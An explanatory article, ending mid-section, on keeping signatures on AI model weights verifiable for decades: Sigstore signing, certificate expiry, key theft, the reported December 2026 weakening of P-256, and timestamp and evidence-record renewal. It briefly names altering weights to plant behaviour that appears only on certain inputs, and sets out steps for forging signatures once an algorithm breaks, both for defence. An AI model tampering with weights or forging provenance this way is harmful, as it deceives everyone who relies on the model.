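# Keeping digital signatures on AI model weights valid over very long periods

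## What does a signature on model weights prove, and why does the proof expire?

A digital signature is a short piece of data that ties a file to whoever controls a particular secret number. Linux distributions have signed their software for decades, so anyone who downloads a program can check where it came from and whether someone has altered it. In 2025 a few AI companies began to do the same for model weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training produces and that determine how a model behaves.

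Model weights need signatures more than most files do, because nobody can judge them by looking. Google, which helped to build the signing tool described below, calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights". Weights also change hands often. One team trains a large model, a second fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular purpose) and a third builds it into an application. These teams often work at different companies and share the model through a model hub, a website that stores models for download. Someone with access to the weights between two of these stages could add a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, and ordinary use might never reveal it. A signature lets the recipient detect that the files have changed.

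### The building blocks

A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, changing one bit gives a quite different value, and finding another file with the same value should be infeasible. Anyone who knows a file's hash can therefore recognise the file.

A key pair is two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. Computing the private key from the public key should be infeasible. To sign, the owner feeds the private key and the hash of the data into a signing algorithm, which produces the signature. A verifier feeds the public key, the signature and a hash newly computed from the data into a matching algorithm, which checks whether the signature is valid. If it is, somebody who held the private key signed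 data with that hash.

The public key is only a number, so the verifier has to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or account. A certificate authority issues it with a start date and an end date. The authority's own key may depend on another certificate, and so on up to a trust anchor, a public key that the verifier accepts without further proof. If the owner loses control of the private key before the end date, the authority can revoke the certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it any longer.

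A timestamp is also a signature. A timestamp authority receives a file's hash, adds the current time and signs the two together, without seeing the file itself. Anyone who trusts that authority has evidence, called a proof of existence, that the file existed no later than that time.

### One model through the signing format

A released model is usually a folder containing several large weight files, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works on. If each file were signed separately, someone could combine files from different versions and every signature would still be valid. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore chose a format for signing the folder as a unit, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

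Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows how to sign a small IBM language model, Granite 3.2 2B Instruct. The signing tool hashes every file and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. It puts the manifest into a standard structure for claims about software (an "in-toto statement"), signs the statement, and wraps the statement and signature in an envelope. An outer layer, the bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature: the public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with an entry from a public log. The tool saves the bundle beside the model as a separate file, model.sig, and leaves the weights unchanged.

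To verify a model, the verifier's software checks the signature over the manifest, then hashes all the model's files again and compares the results with the signed list, according to the tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). When Red Hat deleted the configuration file from the signed Granite folder and ran the check again, the check failed, although no weight had changed. This strictness is right for a new download, but it is awkward for an archive, where small files go missing. A custodian (whoever holds the weights at a given time) could still compare the surviving files one by one, because the manifest lists each hash separately.

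The check passes only if the weight files match the signed ones byte for byte. Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy, in which somebody, usually not the developer, has rounded the weights to a few bits each to save memory. The rounding changes the files' hashes, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could link a copy to the signed weights by repeating the rounding and comparing the output. None of the 198 popular collections of quantized files they examined recorded the compiler and processor settings this requires. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two kinds of missing setting and recreated seven of eight files bit for bit. A signature from the person who made the copy would show who published it, but the copy could still be an unfaithful version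 of the signed weights.

### Who signs today, and with what keys

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. Users check the signatures against a certificate downloaded from NVIDIA. IBM signs its Granite models under the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com through Sigstore, an open-source project that runs signing services for software. IBM still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype in which the company's model hub, Kaggle, signs each model during upload under the uploader's own account.

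The format lets a signer use a bare key pair, a self-issued certificate, a certificate from a company's own or an outside authority, or Sigstore's method, in which the signer keeps no key. The underlying algorithms vary less. For signing with a hardware device, the tool accepts only keys on three standard elliptic curves (P-256, P-384 and P-521), and its worked example uses P-256. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), explains that Sigstore deliberately fixed one elliptic-curve scheme and SHA-256 throughout most of its system because letting users choose algorithms had caused serious vulnerabilities elsewhere. Sigstore has since added a controlled choice of other algorithms. A large share of today's model signatures probably relies on elliptic-curve cryptography.

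*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how data centres load models onto their servers, finds that producers sign their models, but verifying the signatures on download is still a manual step.

### Ten-minute certificates

Keeping a private key secret for years is difficult. Sigstore avoids the difficulty by having signers throw the key away, and Sigstore gives the sequence as follows:

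1. The signer logs in with an account provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a token that proves control of the account.
2. The signer's software creates a new key pair.
3. The software sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, which issues a certificate tying that key to that account for ten minutes.
4. The software signs, then sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log (a public append-only record whose past entries nobody can change without detection).

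The private key exists only in the computer's memory and disappears after signing. The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, so the verifier checks whether it was valid at the moment of signing. If the certificate is valid from t₀ and the signer signed at time t, the condition is t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₀ + 10 minutes. Under the usual rule, that a certificate must be valid at the moment of checking, the verifier would reject every model signed this way once the ten minutes had passed.

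Nothing in the signature establishes t. A signer or a thief can write any date into a file, so the date has to come from somebody else. At first it came from Rekor, Sigstore's log. Sigstore's *Security model* (2022) describes the log's timestamps as protected from later tampering, but its newer *Timestamps* page partly corrects this. In the log's first version, the date comes from Rekor's internal clock, which no outsider can check, and is stored outside the append-only structure, so somebody could change it unnoticed. With the second version, signers get the date from a separate timestamp authority. Sigstore advises having that authority stamp the signature rather than the model, because the verifier needs to know when the signature existed.

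In late 2026, the security company Chainguard found a flaw that showed how much depends on the signing date. Someone with a single stolen login token could keep signing new files under an expired certificate. The flaw has since been fixed, and Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* gives the details.

Over long periods, timestamping mostly shifts the problem to the timestamp authority. The authority signs with its own key, under a certificate that will also expire, and a verifier in 2060 will need a reason to trust that signature too.

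### Four ways the proof expires

The signature in model.sig will pass or fail the same arithmetic check in 2126 as it does now, but how much a pass proves can change.

The proof most often expires because the certificate expires or the authority revokes it. Sigstore says that publishers using certificates that last for years traditionally sign everything again under a new certificate before the old one expires, typically after a long overlap in which files carry both signatures. A publisher that has gone out of business cannot do this. Revocation casts doubt even on signatures that the owner made in good faith, and a verifier who does not know when the signatures were made cannot pick those out. Even checking an expiry date is easy to get wrong in software. Until 2026, a Sigstore library failed to compare the signing time with the expiry date of a long-lived key, so someone holding an expired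 key could go on making signatures that the library accepted. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the severity as low and records the fix.

Someone may also steal the private key. The thief's signatures are mathematically as good as the owner's, and the thief can backdate them. Throwaway keys greatly reduce this danger because no key is left to steal after signing, but an attacker can still take over the signer's account. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a software registry signs whatever arrives, a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Sigstore concedes that if someone takes over an account, Fulcio may issue a certificate to the wrong person. Its defence is that the certificate must appear in a public log, where the real owner can spot it, but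 it adds that misconduct by its own services might go unnoticed if no third party watches the logs. It is reasonable to ask a company to watch the logs during a product's life, but much harder to say who would be watching them eighty years later.

An algorithm break is an advance that makes it practical to forge signatures or hash matches. Unlike key theft, it affects everyone who used the algorithm at once, including those who destroyed their keys. An attacker who can compute private keys from public ones needs only the public key, which is in the certificate in every Sigstore bundle. If the hash function is broken, an attacker could look for a second file that matches an old, genuine signature. Trail of Bits writes that software signatures carry "an invisible expiration date", and gives the example of firmware that stays in use for 20 years under a signature that may be untrustworthy within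 10. Warnings about elliptic curves in December 2026 have made the 10-year figure look less cautious.

The last cause is that the material needed to check a signature can disappear, even without an attacker. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends storing the certificate and the proof of the log entry with the model, so that users can verify it "at any time", even after the certificate has expired. This helps, but the stored material still has to lead to a trust anchor, which comes from elsewhere. For Sigstore, the anchor is a set of keys that five people from different companies and universities set up in a public ceremony. For an NGC model, it is the certificate on NVIDIA's server. To check a Granite model, the verifier must also know which email address to expect and which IBM login service confirmed it. If nobody kept these, an intact signature shows that some key once signed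 the files, but not whose key it was.

### Who vouched, and since when

A signed and timestamped model supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a certain party vouched for the files, and the second is that the files and their signature existed by a certain date.

A signature identifies who published the files, who may not have developed the model. In NVIDIA's own illustration, the "signed" badge is on a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. On Kaggle, a signature would show which account uploaded them. A signature also doesn't verify how the model was made. Sharif notes in a draft standard for attesting to AI models that Sigstore's signing covers model files at rest but not the origin of the training data. A hash alone proves even less. It shows that the bytes have not changed, but Nesbitt (2026) points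 out in *Signing is for the bad days* that it cannot show "whether they were ever the right bytes".

A timestamp proves only that the weights existed by a certain date. Weights timestamped in 2026 may have existed since 2023. But the timestamp also preserves the signature's value as evidence of who signed. If a thief takes the signing key in 2031, a signature that an independent party dated to 2026 is still good evidence about the signer, because the thief didn't have the key then. Without that date, the same signature would be worth almost nothing, since the thief could have made it. The same reasoning applies if the algorithm is broken in 2031. Timestamps are also easier to renew, because anyone who holds the files can request a new one while the old evidence is still sound, whereas only a signer that still exists can vouch again in its own name.

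### Why anyone wants it to last

Signatures on model weights need to last partly because products outlive the signatures on their software, auditors ask about old versions, and a court that wanted to know how a 2026 model behaved would want to run that exact model. Some AI companies have also promised to preserve the weights of models they retire, and those promises are hard to check without evidence that the preserved files are the originals.

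*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers much longer periods. It argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Such an institution could store its goals as complete AI minds and consult them on new questions. Digital error correction would make accidental changes extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years. In the simplest version, the institution keeps several copies, and the chance that random local damage alters the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. It would spread the copies over many places and replace damaged ones, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman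 consider the storage argument solid. They are less certain that an AI system that keeps learning would keep its values, since error correction doesn't prevent changes that come from correctly processing new information. Their remedies include often resetting systems to a well-tested earlier state and, for high-stakes decisions, starting a completely reset copy that has had no chance to drift. They discuss what would be feasible and say little about how likely it is.

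Resetting a system to an earlier state requires knowing which file holds that state. Error correction cannot identify that file, because it preserves a substituted file as accurately as the original. The essay relies on the institution's overwhelming power and on surveillance to deal with hostile people. An archive, a court or a successor company has neither, so it would need evidence about the files that it could check for itself.

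## What happens to existing signatures when their algorithm is broken?

When someone breaks a signature algorithm, the damage extends to signatures that honest people made years earlier, with keys that nobody ever stole. Suppose a company signs a model in 2026 with a key on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, and in 2034 somebody finds an affordable way to compute private keys on that curve. An attacker could then pass off altered weights as the 2026 release:

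1. The attacker copies the company's public key from the certificate in the model's signature file.
2. From the public key, the attacker computes the private key.
3. The attacker alters the weights, hashes the altered files and lists the hashes in a new manifest.
4. The attacker signs the new manifest with the computed private key.
5. The attacker writes a 2026 date into the signature file and publishes it with the altered weights.

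A verifier in 2035 might then find two versions of the model, each with a valid signature under the same genuine certificate. The verifier cannot tell from the signatures which version is genuine, because the attacker signed with the same private key as the company.

### Signing, proof of existence and break

Whether the honest signature keeps any value depends on when somebody independent first recorded that it existed. Call the signing date s, the date of the earliest independent proof of existence p, and the date of the break b. The signature survives if p < b, because it then existed at a time when nobody could have forged it. For a signature from 2026 and a break in 2034, the cases are:

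| Earliest proof that the signature existed (p) | Could a forger have made it? | What a verifier in 2035 can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | No | The company signed these files in or before 2026 |
| 2033 | No | The company signed these files in or before 2033 |
| 2035 | Yes | Nothing about who signed |
| None | Yes | Nothing about who signed |

The condition does not depend on the signing date s. A genuine 2026 signature first timestamped in 2035, after the break, is worth no more as evidence than a forgery, while one timestamped a year before the break is safe. The timestamp must not depend on the broken algorithm, or the attacker could forge the date as well. The break date b is the day the first attacker could compute a private key, which may be long before anyone announces the break.

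A broken algorithm does more damage than the theft of a single key. After a theft, the timestamp authorities' own keys are still secure, so their timestamps can distinguish earlier signatures from the thief's. A break also exposes any certificate authority, log or timestamp authority that used the algorithm. Switching to a new key of the same type doesn't help the signer, because the attacker can compute that key too.

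Adding a stronger key does not protect verifiers that still accept the weak one. Hurst (2026) makes this point about root certificates in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*: if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root, every program that still trusts that root is exposed, even if it already trusts the replacement.

How fast the damage spreads depends on how much the attack costs. If computing one private key costs a hundred million dollars, an attacker will target only a few valuable keys. Until the attack gets cheaper, as attacks usually do, the break will look much like a series of key thefts.

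### What a quantum computer would do

For decades, cryptographers have expected quantum computers to cause such a break. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer compute the private keys for both RSA, the oldest widely used signature method, and elliptic-curve signatures. The algorithm turns finding a key into a search for a repeating pattern, which quantum computers can do efficiently.

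An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Shor's method picks a number a and looks at the remainders when a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N. These remainders repeat every r steps. With N = 15 and a = 7, they run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start again, so r = 4. Raising a to the power r/2 gives 7² = 49. The number just below, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number just above, 50, shares the factor 5, which gives the two primes. This last step fails for some choices of a, in which case the method tries another. For a 2048-bit N, the cycle is far too long to list, but a quantum computer can process a great many exponents in superposition, and the quantum Fourier transform then makes the results that don't fit the cycle cancel out.

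On an elliptic curve, the private key is a whole number d and the public key is a point Q = dG, where dG is a fixed, public point G added to itself d times using the curve's addition rule. An ordinary computer can calculate Q from d in a few hundred steps, but recovering d from Q, known as the discrete logarithm problem, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a 256-bit curve with the classic methods. Shor's algorithm uses the function f(x, y) = xG + yQ. Because Q = dG, this equals (x + dy)G, so raising x by d and lowering y by 1 leaves the result unchanged. A quantum computer running the algorithm finds this repeating shift, which contains d.

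Longer keys give little protection against an attack by a quantum computer. The number of operations grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so breaking P-384, a 384-bit curve, would take three or four times as many operations as breaking P-256. With the classic methods on ordinary computers, it takes 2⁶⁴ times as many.

Published estimates of how large a quantum computer these attacks need have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million noisy qubits running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. For 256-bit curves, a Google-led group estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 500,000 qubits could complete the attack in minutes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, a paper from the same month,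 gives a figure of 26,000 qubits and a few days for P-256, on a different and slower kind of hardware. By all of these estimates, the elliptic curve is easier to break than RSA-2048 because its keys are much shorter. No publicly known quantum computer can run either attack.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They did not name an algorithm or say what resources an attack would require. A news report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, said that British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and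 saw "no immediate threat".

The NSA issued its own advisory the same day, telling operators of national security systems and their suppliers to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, again without naming any.

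Officials and the two companies have confirmed nothing more. Outsiders who read the NSA's technical guidance closely made the link to elliptic curves.

The NSA told operators to look for a list of algorithms that includes EdDSA, the family containing the popular signature scheme Ed25519, and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, such as P-256. The list does not include RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concluded from this list that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be a serious threat only if quantum hardware had also advanced sharply, and the agencies mentioned no such advance.

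Hurst was less sure that the advisory meant someone had found a new attack, because the NSA has recommended P-384 and RSA keys of 3072 bits or more for years. He thought a simpler explanation for the urgency was that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how long it takes to change its systems.

Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that NIST, the US standards agency, has rated P-256 as about as strong as RSA-3072, and so stronger than RSA-2048. Yet the NSA tolerates RSA-2048 where old equipment needs it, but not P-256. Garrett, a security developer who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, sees two possible reasons. The NSA may know of no equipment that supports P-256 but not P-384, or P-256 may now be weaker than RSA-2048.

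The browser makers then gave the second reading more support. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Chrome will still accept RSA-2048 keys from those authorities, as Garrett notes, and P-256 keys belonging to individual websites. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from P-256 but has set no date. Mozilla has no inside information, but its plan assumes that a well-resourced state could already break at least one widely used cryptosystem, according to Rudra's *Mozilla Is Fast-Tracking Post-Quantum Encryption in Firefox to Keep You Protected* (2026).

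Google was among the companies that endorsed the guidance, and meeting a deadline three months away is expensive for everyone involved. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that about one in four unexpired web certificates fall under an affected authority. It is hard to see why Google would single out P-256 unless it had some reason to think the curve weaker than RSA-2048. However, Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer quoted in AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), saw nothing to indicate that the browser makers believe in "a practical break of P-256 today".

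A rumour puts a number on it. Security is usually measured in bits, where x bits means that an attack takes about 2ˣ steps. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports speculation that a new algorithm lowers the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3, and leaves RSA alone:

| Curve | Security before | Security if the rumour is right |
|---|---|---|
| P-256, Ed25519 and other 256-bit curves | 128 bits | about 85 bits |
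| P-384 | 192 bits | 128 bits |

At eighty-five bits, the attack would need several trillion times less computation than before, but it would still be very expensive. Cook's rough guess is that the energy to break one key would cost $100 million, and his calculations ranged from $10 million to $1 billion. The rumour would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384, why Chrome is more worried about certificate authorities than about individual websites, and how a serious discovery could pose no "immediate and widespread" threat. But a rumour that formed after those events would naturally fit them.

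On 7 December, the *New York Times* reported that AI models had found a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*). According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known of it since at least October and OpenAI reproduced the finding in November. Reuters reported that the NSA had shut down the labs' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including a "first look" at findings (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). If so, the details may take a while to come out. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) found no public paper explaining what was wrong with P-256 as of 4 December.

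The evidence makes a non-quantum weakness in 256-bit curves likely, though nobody in government has confirmed it and nobody outside can say what resources an attack would take. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew of a feasible but resource-intensive attack by 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its recommendations. This is speculation. If it were true, the break date b for the NSA would fall ten years before AI companies began signing weights, so no timestamp on a P-256 model signature could rule out the NSA as a forger, though it would still rule out everyone else.

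Hurst expects nearly all the affected P-256 web certificates to expire before Chrome's deadline, and their replacements will come from authorities with other keys. An archive cannot replace a signature from 2026 in this way, because the new signature would have a later date. Chrome's deadline also doesn't force model signers to change, because it covers only publicly trusted web certificates. A company that signs its models under its own private P-256 authority can continue to do so.

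### NIST's timetable

NIST has been planning to retire RSA and elliptic curves because of quantum computers. Its November 2024 draft would deprecate RSA-2048 and other keys with 112 bits of security after 2030, meaning that people could keep using them at some risk. It would disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. P-256, which has 128 bits of security, could stay in full use until then. If the December inferences are right, P-256 is weaker than RSA-2048, and the draft would retire them in the wrong order.

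NIST approved the final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) on 21 October 2026. The report identifies the quantum-vulnerable standards and the ones that should replace them. It supports a June 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems first.

Six weeks later its timeline was out of date. On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition. Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a faster schedule for retiring the old algorithms and is reassessing whether they are adequate in the meantime. NIST also said it was confident in its post-quantum standards, but Soghoian notes that this statement seems to refer only to the lattice results Anthropic published in November, not to the undisclosed findings. According to Hurst, Britain has kept its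 existing timetable, which calls for the most important work to be finished by 1 January 2031.

These dates are deadlines for organisations to stop making signatures with an algorithm. A custodian can also treat them as the latest sensible dates for getting independent proof that the old signatures exist. But NIST based the schedule on forecasts about quantum computers, and the December discoveries appear to have come from ordinary computers, so a custodian who planned to wait until 2034 would have been relying on the wrong forecast.

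### A Sigstore-signed model, part by part

A model signature made through Sigstore with a throwaway key depends on several different keys. Sigstore publishes its services' public keys in a trust file that verifiers' software downloads. The entries below give the key types in use in 2025 and what an attacker could do if 256-bit elliptic curves were broken but P-384 and SHA-256 were not.

| Part | Algorithm | What the attacker could do |
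|---|---|---|
| Signer's throwaway key | P-256 | Sign altered weights under a genuine certificate |
| Fulcio, the certificate authority | P-384 | Nothing: certificates remain sound |
| Rekor, first version of the log | P-256 | Forge a log entry with any date |
| Rekor, second version of the log | Ed25519 | Forge a log entry, but not its date |
| Timestamp authority | P-384 | Nothing: dates remain sound |
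| Root keys that sign the trust file | P-256 | Replace the keys of all the services above |
| Hashes in the manifest | SHA-256 | Nothing: files still match or fail to match |

If the signer used the first version of the log, the date comes from Rekor. An attacker would need two private keys, Rekor's and the throwaway key from any certificate that Fulcio has issued to the signer's account. Any of these certificates will work because they name the account, not the model. The attacker signs an altered manifest with the throwaway key, then uses Rekor's key to make a log entry dated within the certificate's ten minutes. A verifier who checks only the files beside the model will accept the forgery. At Cook's middle figure, the first forgery costs about $200 million. The next costs less because Rekor's key works for every model in the log.

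The verifier could still trust the certificate to show that somebody in control of the account requested it from Fulcio at that time, but it would no longer show which files they signed. The forged entry exists only in the attacker's bundle, so a verifier with a copy of the real log from before the break would find the genuine entry there and not the forged one.

With the second version of the log, the signer gets the date from the separate timestamp authority. The attacker can still compute the throwaway key and sign altered weights with it. But the new signature needs a timestamp from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, which passed years ago, and the attacker cannot forge one without breaking P-384. The forgery therefore fails, while the honest signature still passes. Signatures made with the second version should survive the loss of 256-bit curves, though those made with the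 first may not.

All of this assumes that the verifier has the right trust file. Five people hold the root keys, and three of them together can approve a new version of the file. Somebody who computed three of those keys could issue a trust file listing a false certificate authority and a false timestamp authority, and a verifier who downloaded it after the break would accept whatever those authorities had signed. Verifiers can avoid this by using a copy of the trust file from before the break, which is small enough to store with every model.

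A large quantum computer that could break P-256 would break P-384 soon after. The certificates and timestamps that rely on P-384 could then no longer be trusted, and only the hashes would remain secure.

If a publisher signed its models with a long-lived P-256 key and no timestamps, an attacker who can break 256-bit curves needs to compute only that one private key to forge any of those releases. A verifier could then recognise the genuine weights only by getting their hashes from another source, such as another archive's catalogue or a printed paper from the year of release.

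## How does a timestamp keep an old signature valid?

A timestamp can show that a signature existed before anyone could have forged it, but the timestamp is itself a signature and expires for the same reasons. The usual remedy is to add a new timestamp over the old one while it is still valid, and to repeat this for as long as anyone needs the proof.

### A single timestamp

Most timestamp authorities follow RFC 3161, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2001. The IETF writes technical standards for the internet and issues them in a numbered series, the RFCs. Getting a timestamp takes three steps:

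1. The requester hashes the data and sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and usually a random number.
2. The authority reads the time from its own clock and signs the hash, the time and the random number together.
3. The authority returns the signed result, called a token. The requester checks that the random number is the same, which rules out a replayed old answer, and stores the token.

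A verifier can check the token years later without contacting the authority. Schrock (2026), in *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)*, describes how the verifier's software confirms that the token has the right structure, hashes the data again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature. Schrock accepts only authority keys that the verifier stored beforehand. Most software also accepts a key if a chain of certificates connects it to a trust anchor.

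A token that passes verification shows that the data existed by the stated time. It doesn't show that the authority's clock was right, that nobody timestamped the data earlier, or that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate since.

The requester also chooses what to hash. For COSE, a compact format for signed messages, IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* describes signing first and then sending the authority a hash of the signature, so the token records when the signature existed. An earlier draft of that standard, IETF's *TST Header* (2025), also describes the reverse order, in which the authority stamps the data and the signer then signs the data and the token together. The reverse order does not protect against later theft of the signing key. Someone who stole the key in 2031 could take a file with a genuine 2026 token and sign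 both. The token would correctly show that the file existed in 2026, but not when the signature was made.

### One timestamp for a whole archive

An archive with a million files doesn't have to buy a million timestamps. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, set out a way to cover all the files with one. Their standard, RFC 4998, is meant for data such as signed documents that an archive may have to keep for 30 years or more. The archive proceeds as follows:

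1. It collects the files and decides which of them belong together, for example a document and its signature.
2. It hashes every file. If several files form a group, it sorts their hashes, joins them and hashes the result, which gives one value for the group.
3. It divides the hashes into small sets, sorts and joins the hashes in each set, and hashes each result. It repeats this with the new values until only one is left. The whole structure is called a hash tree and the last value is its root.
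4. It gets a timestamp on the root.
5. For each file, it keeps the few hashes that someone would need to calculate the root from that file.

The stored hashes and the timestamp together form an archive timestamp. Changing a file changes its hash and every value between it and the root, so the root no longer matches the timestamp. If each set contains two hashes, one of a million files needs about 20 stored hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The archive can show a court the proof for one file without producing the others, and can delete a file without affecting the proofs for the rest.

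A verifier will also need the authority's certificate and evidence that nobody had revoked it at the time. Gondrom and colleagues require archives to keep both, preferably inside the token, so that the next timestamp covers them. An evidence record also has an optional field for trust anchors and for notes on how long each algorithm was considered safe, such as "SHA1 valid until 2010". No timestamp covers this field, so a verifier has to check its contents against another source.

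### Timestamp renewal and hash-tree renewal

An archive timestamp depends on the authority's signature and on the hash function used to build the tree. Either can weaken on its own, and the standard provides a different repair for each.

| | Timestamp renewal | Hash-tree renewal |
|---|---|---|
| When the archive needs it | The authority's certificate is about to expire, its key is at risk, or its signature algorithm is weakening | The tree's hash function is weakening |
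| What the new timestamp covers | The previous timestamp | Every archived file and all the earlier evidence about it |
| Hash function for the new tree | The same as before | A stronger one |
| Must the archive read the files again? | No | Yes, all of them |

Timestamp renewal takes little work because the archive can collect all its old timestamps, build a hash tree from them, and cover the tree with a single new timestamp. A series of timestamps made this way is called a chain. Hash-tree renewal starts a new chain and takes much more work, which for model weights can mean reading an enormous amount of data.

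Timestamp renewal can't repair a weak hash function, because it doesn't rehash the files. If an attacker could produce altered weights with the same SHA-256 value as the originals, every value in the tree would stay the same and every timestamp would still match, however many the archive had added and however strong their signatures. The archive has to record a stronger hash of the genuine files while the old hash can still identify them.

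After each renewal, the custodian only has to monitor the newest archive timestamp and the algorithms it uses. Gondrom and colleagues leave it to the custodian to find out when an algorithm is weakening, and say that every renewed timestamp should be of at least the same quality as the first.

### Four model files from 2026 to 2050

Suppose a company releases a model as four files: two weight files (d₁ and d₂), a configuration file (d₃) and a tokenizer (d₄). It signs the manifest with a P-256 key under a three-year certificate, which produces a fifth file, model.sig (s). An archive stores all five files on the day of release. The later dates in this example are invented, and each timestamp authority's certificate lasts ten years.

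| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2026 | The archive gets timestamp T₁, which the authority signs with P-384 |
| 2033 | The archive renews the timestamp: T₂ has a post-quantum signature |
| 2035 | Someone breaks elliptic-curve signatures |
| 2041 | The archive renews the hash tree with a new hash function and gets T₃ |
| 2045 | Someone breaks SHA-256 |
| 2050 | A verifier checks the files |

Let H be SHA-256. H(x, y) means that the archive puts x and y in ascending order, joins them and hashes the result. In 2026 the archive computes:

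- h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄), hₛ = H(s)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- r = H(h₁₂, h₃₄, hₛ), the root
- T₁ = timestamp on r

For the first weight file, d₁, the archive keeps two lists, (h₁, h₂) and (h₃₄, hₛ). Anyone with the file can hash it, find h₁ in the first list, compute h₁₂ from that list, add h₁₂ to the second list and compute r.

In 2033 quantum computers are improving, and the archive expects P-384 to fall. It sends an authority the hash of the old timestamp:

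- T₂ = timestamp on H(T₁)

Creating T₂ doesn't involve opening the model files. Two years later, an attacker can compute the private key that signed T₁ and use it to forge a timestamp dated 2026 for any file. But T₂ shows that the genuine T₁ existed in 2033, when nobody could have forged it.

By 2041 researchers are making progress against SHA-256, so the archive chooses a stronger function, G. For each file it gathers all the evidence collected so far. For d₁ this evidence, E₁, consists of the two lists, T₁ and T₂. The archive then hashes the file and the evidence together:

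- g₁ = G(G(d₁), G(E₁)), and in the same way g₂, g₃, g₄ and gₛ
- g₁₂ = G(g₁, g₂) and g₃₄ = G(g₃, g₄)
- R = G(g₁₂, g₃₄, gₛ), the new root
- T₃ = timestamp on R

When SHA-256 breaks in 2045, an attacker may find a different weight file with the hash h₁. That file will still have a different value under G, so it will not lead to R.

The standard is ambiguous about g₁. Its numbered instructions join G(d₁) and G(E₁) in that order, but the notes to its worked example sort them before joining them, as here. The results differ when G(E₁) is smaller, which happens about half the time. The archive should record which reading it followed, or a verifier may have to try both.

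The weight files themselves have to be in the tree, because archiving model.sig alone would not protect them. The manifest inside model.sig lists every file's hash, but those are SHA-256 hashes, and rehashing model.sig with G would not make them any stronger. After 2045, altered weights could also match the manifest.

### Checking the record from newest to oldest

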